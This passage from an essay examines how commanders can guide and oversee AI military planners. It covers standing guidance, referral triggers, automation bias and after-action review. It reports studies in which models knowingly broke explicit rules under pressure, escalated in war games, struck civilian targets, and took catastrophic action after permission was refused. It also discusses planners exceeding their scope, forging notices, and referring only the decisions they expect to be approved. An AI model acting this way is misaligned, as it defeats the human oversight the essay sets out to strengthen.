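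When a contract does not cover a case, someone still has to decide what to do, and much of the economic theory is about who that should be. One early result is that authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have the larger effect on what the two parties produce together. For the relief column, this suggests letting the planner decide matters of fuel and timing that the order omits, and leaving omitted matters of surrender, neutral states and inhabited places to the commander. A clause like that can assign authority over events nobody has imagined, but it doesn't settle what to do about them, and someone must still decide which category a new event belongs to.

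Reserving a decision for the commander does little good if she lacks the information to make it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. If the commander reserves the decision about the surrender but sees only a two-line summary from the planner, she has formal authority but the planner has most of the real authority. In the model, an agent also has less reason to gather information if it expects its principal to intervene. This would affect a planner only if its training had rewarded it for getting its own plans adopted.

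Another result is that rewarding a goal that is easy to measure can draw effort away from goals that are hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, which tests capture badly, so a fixed salary may work better. The column's arrival time is easier to measure than the goodwill of the villages on its route. A commander who stresses the 72-hour deadline in every paragraph may therefore get worse conduct in the villages than one who allows a few hours' slack.

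### What replaces courts and shared norms

A written contract between people is only part of their agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker who is paid a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because if she broke it she could lose money, her job or her reputation, or simply feel ashamed. If she and her employer disagree about what the contract implied, a court can settle the matter. A robot whose only goal is to move boxes has no reason to avoid the vase and will knock it over.

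A rule against breaking vases would not solve the problem. The boxes a robot is carrying might contain equipment that trauma patients need at once, or the vase in its path might be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to predict how a community would judge an action in context, and to count expected condemnation against it. They present this as a conjecture and a research programme, and report no experiment.

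Today's language models are trained on text full of people praising and blaming one another, so a planner built on one can often describe how officers or lawyers would judge a plan. But it may not give their judgment enough weight when it chooses. In war it is also unclear whose judgment should count, since a navy, its allies and a neutral government may see the same act differently. The law of war is the closest they have to a shared norm, and it leaves many choices open.

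A headquarters can also serve as a rough substitute for the courts by ruling on gaps as they appear and giving the planner its past rulings as precedents. During an operation, the planner can refer a decision to headquarters for a ruling, if someone answers in time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that how readily a system refers decisions might even show how well its goals match those of its principal, because a badly matched system loses more when a human overrules it. They warn against just counting referrals, since a system could refer only the decisions where it expects agreement. Staff would have to look at which decisions the planner referred and which it made itself.

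### Half a page of guidance for a shipping lane

Suppose a headquarters puts a planner in charge of protecting merchant ships in a strait during a war. The planner assigns four frigates and a dozen patrol drones to convoys, and human captains carry out its orders. This is its guidance:

1. Purpose: keep food and fuel reaching the port without drawing neutral states into the war.
2. Priorities: protect lives before cargo, and cargo before the timetable.
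3. Closed zone: send no ship into the mined zone marked on the chart, and escort none through it.
4. Hospital ships: give any hospital ship the escort it asks for, whatever its flag.
5. Convoys: keep at least one frigate with every convoy.
6. Approaching boats: if an unidentified boat comes within 2 nautical miles of a convoy, order the nearest frigate to warn it. If the boat keeps coming and passes 0.5 nautical miles, the frigate's captain may fire to disable it.
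7. Other force: apart from clause 6, fire only in self-defence.
8. Referral: refer any decision that could draw a neutral state into the war.
9. Lost contact: if headquarters does not answer within 20 minutes, continue the last approved convoy plan and begin nothing new.

Clause 6 of the standing guidance covers an unidentified speedboat heading for a convoy. The planner orders a warning when the boat is 2 nautical miles away, and the captain may fire at 0.5. The commander can therefore work out before the operation that the crew of a boat travelling at 30 knots would have three minutes to turn away after the warning. She can also see that at 60 knots they would have only 90 seconds, and change the distances if she thinks that is too short.

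The next day, twelve merchant ships anchor outside the strait after receiving a forged notice that their insurers have cancelled their cover. None of the nine clauses mentions insurance, but the purpose in clause 1 covers the event because food and fuel have stopped arriving. The planner could ask headquarters to call the insurers and have the frigates broadcast a correction. It could also get the ships moving by sending a forged notice of its own, which no clause forbids. A naval officer would probably reject the forgery without being told to. The commander can't assume the planner would do the same unless she has tested it on something similar.

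On the third day, a neutral hospital ship with 300 patients asks for an escort through the closed zone. Going around the zone would take 14 hours longer, and the ship's doctors expect some patients to die in that time. Clause 4 requires the escort and clause 3 forbids it. Clause 2 puts lives first, but a mine could also kill the 200 people on the frigate, and the clause does not specify how much risk to them is justified to save the patients.

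Clause 8 sends the decision to headquarters if the planner concludes that refusing to escort the hospital ship, or leading it into a minefield, could bring the ship's government into the war. If nobody answers within 20 minutes, clause 9 keeps the frigate with its convoy. The hospital ship then gets no escort, although nobody has weighed the risk to its patients against the risk to the frigate's crew.

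The law also does not settle whether the headquarters should send the ship around. The Second Geneva Convention protects hospital ships from attack but lets the warring parties set the ships' course or order them away, so the headquarters is allowed to reroute the ship.

Then the hospital ship's captain announces that he will go through alone. The planner could send him the chart of known mines, which might save the ship but would show anyone listening where the gaps are. No clause mentions this case. Clause 9 forbids starting anything new, but it is unclear whether that includes sending a chart.

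Staff who rehearsed this event could add a sentence to the guidance: "If clauses 3 and 4 conflict, follow clause 3 and offer an escort round the zone." The planner's answer would then be easy to predict, and the commander would have accepted in advance that some patients may die on the longer route. Such conflicts become harder to find as guidance grows. Nine clauses form 36 pairs, few enough for staff to check one by one, but 100 clauses form 4,950. If the intent for a future war ran to tens of thousands of pages, as James Lacey estimates, nobody could check it for conflicts by hand.

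### Advice that changed how models behaved

Guidance also has to influence the planner. In their 2025 version of the eight-country crisis, Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words, and separately lowered the temperature. They ran their small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each change. Higher scores mean more escalation:

| Change | Average escalation score | Fall |
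|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| A short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to think about balancing goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| An instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1.0 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

Giving the model information about escalation did little by itself. Its behavior changed much more when it had to write out its own thoughts on de-escalation before acting. That instruction cut violent escalation by over 80%, and nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. With only ten games, the true rate of nuclear action could still be one game in four. The countries also kept escalating, though more slowly.

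None of the added sentences prohibited anything, so the experiment shows that advice can shift a model's tendencies but does not show that a model will respect a limit. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a planner that gave in to every threat would score very well on their scale.

Other parts of a model's instructions can affect its choices more than the advice in them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* tested eight leading models on nuclear crises and found that their choices depended more on which country they were playing than on sentences urging a nuclear strike.

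### When nobody mentions the law

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) shows what can happen when guidance leaves out something every officer knows. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air war among six countries, 30 with each of three models. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on targets with both military and civilian uses (such as railway stations), and five on purely civilian targets (such as hospitals and refugee camps).

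The models were told to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives, but their instructions included nothing about the law of war. The option to strike a refugee camp was described as causing "extensive civilian harm". Even so, at least one country attacked a civilian target in about two-thirds of runs with Llama 3.1, one-third with GPT-4o and one-sixth with Gemini 2.5.

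Strikes on civilian targets were a small share of the possible actions. The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a run, and Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes, or about one in 70. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9, or one in 280. Even a low error rate per decision can mean a high chance of at least one serious violation in a campaign. The share of days on which at least one country attacked a civilian target also rose during the war, from 2.5% in the first four days to 25.3% in the last five, so a rehearsal that stopped on day four would have missed most of these attacks.

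All three models are now old, and half of the options on the list were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. The models also did not disobey anyone, since nobody had told them to spare civilians. Rerunning the simulated war with one added sentence, "Never attack civilian targets", would show how much an explicit prohibition achieves, but Drinkall did not try this.

### Models that know the rule and break it

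The most detailed evidence on explicit rules comes from office purchasing. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose a supplier of printer toner. The models' instructions told them to keep costs down, but also included an environmental regulation that called for certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. These are the shares of runs in which five of the models complied:

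| Model | Rule worded as an order | Order plus a small, unlikely fine | Rule worded as information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

When the rule was an order and the instructions mentioned no penalty, ten of the 12 models always complied. Seven of the 12 complied less often when the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, apparently because they treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. Economists found the same effect at day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often once there was a fine for it. The drop in the last column is harder to interpret because the informational wording quoted in the paper does not mention certification, so some models may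 not have inferred what the regulation required.

The safest wording for a commander seems to be a plain order with no explanation, but mission command relies on explaining the reasons for orders. "Do not cross the border, because it would bring another army into the war" gives a reason. "Do not cross the border. Small incursions usually lead only to a diplomatic protest" tells the planner that the consequence is usually mild, and a planner that is behind schedule might accept a protest and cross. Nobody appears to have tested whether giving a reason weakens a prohibition as stating a mild consequence does.

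Pressure also weakened compliance. Managers' requests, employees' deadlines and news of what other agents had got away with each caused many violations. The models rarely overlooked the rule, since their stated reasoning mentioned it in 96% of more than 6,000 violations. Two other test designs look for the same behaviour. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether agents knowingly break a restriction to improve a performance figure. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) pairs rules such as "No air travel" with tasks that require urgent arrival. It hypothesises that agents mistake a refusal for a failure, and it scores a justified refusal as a success. A commander could put the same principle in her guidance: "If you cannot reach the port without entering the closed zone, stop and report, and that will count as a success."

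*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found disobedience when the stakes were much higher than in buying toner. It reports 14,400 simulations with 12 models, in crises where the agent could take a catastrophic action such as a nuclear strike. Some agents took such action even after being refused permission. Those models are also old, and agents may give a simulated refusal less weight than a real one, but the result shows that requiring a planner to ask first is not enough if it can act without permission.

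A planner can also exceed its authority without hurting anyone. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) classifies exceeding an assignment separately from causing harm, and its scenarios include ordinary pressures as well as malicious commands. Suppose the planner moves a frigate from one convoy to another without permission and both convoys arrive safely. A headquarters that investigates only damage would not record this evidence that the planner does not keep to its limits. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their agents had acted outside their permitted scope.

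### What a commander can count on

Guidance is most reliable when something other than the planner enforces it. If a separate program rejects every order with coordinates inside the mined zone, the frigates will receive no order to enter it, however the language model interprets clause 3. This holds as long as the chart is right and every order passes through the program. Guidance can also reliably settle who has the right to decide and what the people involved will do. The captains, for example, know the distance at which clause 6 lets them fire.

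Instructions that only the planner enforces work some of the time, and how often depends on the model, the wording and the pressure to break them. If a planner follows a clause 99% of the time and the clause comes up 100 times, it has a 63% chance of breaching it at least once. Staff should test each important clause in the conditions most likely to break it. A test of clause 3 might include a late convoy, an impatient admiral and a patient who will die on the longer route.

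Guidance cannot include a value judgment that its writers have not made. The nine clauses do not specify how much danger to a frigate's crew is acceptable for the sake of 300 patients, and a tenth clause could do so only if the commander or her government were willing to choose a figure. Otherwise, either the planner or a person has to decide when the hospital ship calls, and the guidance can settle only which of them it should be.

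## What human oversight can catch in time

If the guidance requires the hospital ship's request to go to headquarters, someone there has to notice, understand and answer it within 20 minutes. People can also test the planner before the war, approve or veto its plans, watch it work, stop it, and review its decisions afterwards. Later checks require less guessing about what will go wrong than early ones, but they may reveal a problem too late to prevent the harm.

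### Testing before use

Testers can spend months on a planner before anyone depends on it. They find the failures they look for and some others that happen often enough to turn up by chance. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) illustrates what they miss by sorting self-driving cars' 2023 crashes in California by cause. In 50% of them, another vehicle hit the car from behind after it braked hard, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist. In 33%, the car responded badly to something unexpected that someone else did. Missed obstacles caused 10% and bad plans 7%. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the last two kinds of crash, and the kinds that made up the other 83% emerged only on public roads.

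These figures leave out the crashes that testing prevented, so they don't show that testing finds only 17% of failures. Some crashes in the largest group may also be ordinary rear-end collisions, which make up about 30% of crashes with human drivers. But the figures support Cummings's warning against testing military AI only in simulation. She wants governments to build physical test ranges. For an autonomous planner, the equivalent would be a field exercise with real radios, tired staff and lorries that break down.

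The tests should cover the supervisors too. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI governance researcher, asked for tests under realistic time pressure that also show whether operators can interrupt the system. She spoke on 16 September 2026 at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*.

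### Approving or vetoing each plan

An officer who approves each plan can catch mistakes the planner makes because it lacks information, but approval adds much less when the officer sees only the planner's report. The September hearing opened with an example from Kirkuk in 2004, when an American patrol met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. The squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw panic in one man's face and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An officer at headquarters who had read only that two men were firing a machine gun might have approved an attack.

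If a planner makes 400 decisions a day and an officer spends ten minutes on each, approving them all would take about 67 hours, enough work for nine officers on eight-hour shifts. One officer covering them all in a single shift would have 72 seconds for each decision.

Under a right of veto, the plan goes ahead unless an officer objects within a set time, such as two minutes. Routine orders don't have to wait for an answer, but nobody can tell whether a silent officer agrees or is distracted. If she stops paying attention, the column keeps going despite any mistakes in the plan, whereas it would halt if the plan needed her approval.

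### How people use a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the system is more reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people who knew a little more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. Participants also switched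 three to four percentage points more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, which is when they were least able to check the advice. Because some of the advice was right, these rates measure how readily people followed the AI, not how often it misled them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a second experiment, which did measure mistakes. In it, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task and were compared with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the others 18.2%. These estimates adjust for differences such as skill at the task.

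Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Switching more often is sensible if the description is true, but if a supplier exaggerates its test results, officers who respond the same way would trust the planner too much.

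Cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. These percentages are harder to interpret. The comparison includes 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice, so the 44% may include trials in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the advice, leaving nothing to change.

Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both killed people. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, in an organisation that relied on automated settings by default. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues' brief account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly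 identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Telling officers to trust a planner more might prevent accidents like the Vincennes shootdown but cause accidents like the Patriot ones.

Improving the planner could also make its supervisors worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 good plans in a row may not read the next one closely.

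### Asking the planner for its reasons

An officer who doubts a plan will probably ask why the planner chose it. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a Carnegie Endowment workshop on a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They offered participants an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences. The participants immediately wanted to know more about the system and to weigh its advice against that of the human experts in the room. Hill and Blair cite this simulation as evidence that leaders hesitate over AI advice, but the participants were technology and regional experts. The workshop shows what such experts would ask, but it did not measure how long leaders would take to decide.

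Participants also saw a risk that people would defer too much to an AI system. One compared having such a system at a National Security Council meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh think an analyst might hesitate to contradict it, especially when time is short. Even a group that questioned the planner at first could therefore come to defer to it.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, doubts that explanations much help the people who deploy a system. He argues that they mainly help engineers design it and diagnose its failures. In his view, users need to know when the system will work and when it will fail, and they can learn that by training with it, much as soldiers learn to work with animals in combat roles. Wood also fears that explanations will make the system seem more reliable than it is. His case is a philosophical argument, not an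 experiment, but a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues gives it some support. The review found that the best protection against automation bias is a design that makes people check the output for themselves, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

The forecasting study proposed earlier could show the planner's explanations to only half of the officers, to test whether explanations help people predict its actions. If that half made more confident forecasts than the other half but no more accurate ones, the explanations would be doing harm.

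Even explanations that fail this test could help officers decide whether to approve a plan. If the planner reports that it chose the ford because the bridge is down, an officer who knows that engineers repaired the bridge this morning can correct the error at once. To do so, she needs to see only the facts the planner relied on, which are easier to check than its reasoning.

### Referring only some decisions

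Referral saves time by sending headquarters only the decisions that seem to need a human. Suppose the planner makes 400 decisions a day and 8 of them need a human. If its referral trigger catches 90% of those 8 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 392, headquarters receives about 46 cases a day, about 7 of which need a human. Reviewing all 46 at ten minutes each takes nearly eight hours, and the planner still makes almost one decision a day that a person should have made.

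A stricter trigger sends up fewer cases but misses more of the important ones, and a looser trigger does the reverse. With illustrative figures, the choice looks like this:

| Trigger | Important cases caught | Other cases flagged | Referrals a day | Time at ten minutes each | Important cases missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | 70% | 2% | 13 | 2 h 14 min | 2.4 |
| **Medium** | 90% | 10% | 46 | 7 h 44 min | 0.8 |
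| **Loose** | 98% | 30% | 125 | 20 h 54 min | 0.16 |

The best trigger depends on how much time the officers have. Three officers on eight-hour shifts can handle the loose trigger, which misses an important case only about once in six days. For one officer with four hours, even the medium trigger produces too many cases. She can examine only 24 of the 46, and if she takes them in order of arrival, fewer than four of those will be important. She could finish all 13 cases from the strict trigger, and between five and six of them would be important.

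The officer could spend five minutes on each case and get through all 46 in four hours, but this would help only if she still decided well. Suppose she made the right decision in 95% of important cases at ten minutes each and in 75% at five. She would then get 5.4 right a day at five minutes with the medium trigger and 5.3 at ten minutes with the strict one, so hurrying would gain almost nothing.

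Daily averages also understate the workload in the busiest hours. If half of the medium trigger's cases arrive evenly during a two-hour battle, one officer needs almost four hours to work through them. The shipping planner's guidance gives headquarters 20 minutes to answer each case. If the officer took the cases in order, only the first three would get an answer in time. If she skipped those that had already expired, she could answer about half, and the planner would apply its default for lost contact to the rest. An enemy who knew that offers of surrender went to headquarters could create such a backlog by sending several false offers.

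The missed cases may also be worse than average. A planner is most likely to fail to alert a human when it classifies a situation as routine, as it might with the insurers' forged notice. A second trigger that works differently, such as disagreement between independent planners, could catch some of these cases, but it would add false alarms.

### Watching the planner work

People who monitor a planner can notice a pattern that no single decision reveals. Ten orders might each move a few guns towards a neutral country's border for a good reason, but together look like preparation for an invasion. An officer watching a map could see this within an hour, if the map showed the movements and she knew what to look for.

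She may also miss a problem because no alarm alerts her to it. Psychologists call this an error of omission. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment could not measure such errors because participants never had to notice a problem without prompting. Hill and Blair expect that people monitoring a very fast system will either approve whatever it produces or slow it down to human speed and lose the advantage they wanted it for.

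Army Cyber Command still keeps a human in the loop, but it is trying to give its AI agents more autonomy in small steps. The programme began in April 2026 with a few roles, such as data engineers, and the command has since mapped out a full cyber protection team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, described daily sessions in which people check the agents' work and retrain them if necessary (MeriTalk, 2026). Through Project Griffin, the Army is also buying a system that would respond to intruders on its networks by itself, within limits that people set.

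Such a command can safely stop checking a common task sooner than a rare one. If an agent completes a task 300 times without a serious error, its supervisors can be about 95% confident that its rate of serious errors under those conditions is below 1%. A task that arises 100 times a day would reach that number in three days, but one that arises ten times a week would take 30 weeks. Strictly, the count starts again whenever someone retrains the agent. Decisions about surrender or neutral states are too rare for a planner to build up such a record during a single war.

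### Stopping is also a move

The enemy can keep attacking after a commander stops the planner. A column that halts halfway across a ford has soldiers on both banks and cannot easily defend either. Even on a safe road, waiting uses up some of the 72 hours, and the garrison may not hold out.

Suppose an officer sees a strange order and thinks the planner may be malfunctioning. If it is, she will lose 40 lorries by obeying. Halting to check will reveal any fault, but enemy artillery can reach the road and will destroy three lorries during the halt. She should halt if the chance of a malfunction is above 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. On a road out of the enemy's range, she would lose almost nothing by halting, so she should check at the slightest doubt.

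The way a system stops can also cause harm. Cummings recounts a 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car from the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Because it no longer detected her, it then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. A planner that works out its own halt orders relies on the same picture of the battlefield that may have misled it. Staff could instead write the halt orders beforehand and have a separate program send them.

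Human operators may stop a system too late to prevent harm. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) describes a US Navy test in which a drone escaped human control for three minutes and caused a tugboat to capsize. The Coast Guard had to rescue the captain.

The enemy may not believe that an accidental attack was an accident. Chivvis and Kavanagh found that their experts struggled to interpret China's intentions after learning that China might have removed people from its decisions. They also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved. A commander who stops her planner after such an accident should therefore expect some disbelief, but she should still tell the other side why she stopped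 it. Otherwise, the enemy may mistake the halt for a pause before the next attack.

### Reviewing decisions afterwards

A review takes weeks or months and cannot undo any harm. It can find faults that will recur, including bad data and supervisors who approve everything, but only if someone keeps the records and reads them.

The September hearing dealt with a strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A Tomahawk missile hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Iran war, and UN and Iranian officials say it killed at least 168 people. American military investigators said that US forces had probably carried out the strike. MCAC's *Top US intelligence officials set to testify about Iran war*, a news report on a Maryland state website, attributes the strike to outdated intelligence. According to Military Times, the school had once been inside a Revolutionary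 Guard compound, but a wall had separated the two since at least 2016, and the school had its own website. The Pentagon had not published its findings by the time of the hearing, and no public finding shows that AI helped select the school as a target.

If outdated intelligence was the cause, the people who approved the strike missed an error that a recent photograph could have exposed, whatever part software played. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the hearing that AI can help with this kind of check by detecting changes in imagery.

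*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that AI tools, including Claude, flagged potential targets for commanders during the war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions." But Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, says in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* that Congress doesn't have enough detail to know whether a person always approves strikes. The armed forces may not always know either. Hehir, a critic of autonomous weapons, writes that when asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

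The office that would learn from such cases has also weakened. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Members of Congress have proposed several remedies. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted a draft amendment in June that would require reports on AI systems' false positives, false negatives and any targeting decisions made without human confirmation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning.

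Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned the hearing that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex AI system reached a recommendation. They will have a better chance if the headquarters records what data the planner had, what it recommended, what the officer saw and how long she looked at it.

### Control or formality

Mysyshyn told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. On this view, the officer is there mainly to take the blame. Cummings thinks weapons operate too fast for people to supervise meaningfully, and would have people certify them before use instead.

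Humans can supervise a planner more closely than a missile because a headquarters can partly choose its own pace. It could hold every order that isn't urgent for an hour before release, so officers would have time to read the plan instead of only two minutes to veto it. It could also configure the planner to make fewer, larger decisions. If the planner combined its 400 daily decisions into 40 plans, one officer could read them all in under seven hours at ten minutes each, without relying on a referral trigger that might miss some. But a bad decision might be hard to spot among the nine good ones in the same plan.

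Training may also help. The West Point results are encouraging, and Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that prior experience with an AI system could determine whether the system helps or harms a group in a crisis. But nobody has shown that officers who resist bad advice about a single aircraft would also notice a bad assumption in a 40-page plan when tired.

A 99% approval rate may mean that the planner is very good or that nobody reads its plans, so approval rates can't show how well officers catch errors. Exercise controllers could measure this by planting serious errors in some plans without telling the officers which ones. If officers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between about 67% and 89%. The controllers should also include sound plans that look strange, because an officer who rejects everything unusual would also catch most errors. They should repeat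 the test at several workloads to find the level at which officers stop noticing errors.

Suppose the test shows that officers catch 80% of bad plans and wrongly block 5% of good ones. If 20 plans in 1,000 are bad, approval stops 16 of them and blocks 49 good ones, so approval is worthwhile if a bad plan does more than about three times as much damage as blocking a good one. If a better planner produces only two bad plans in 1,000, approval stops 1.6 and blocks about 50, so a bad plan would have to do about 31 times as much damage for approval to be worthwhile. A mistake over fuel deliveries would rarely do that much damage, but crossing the neutral border easily could.
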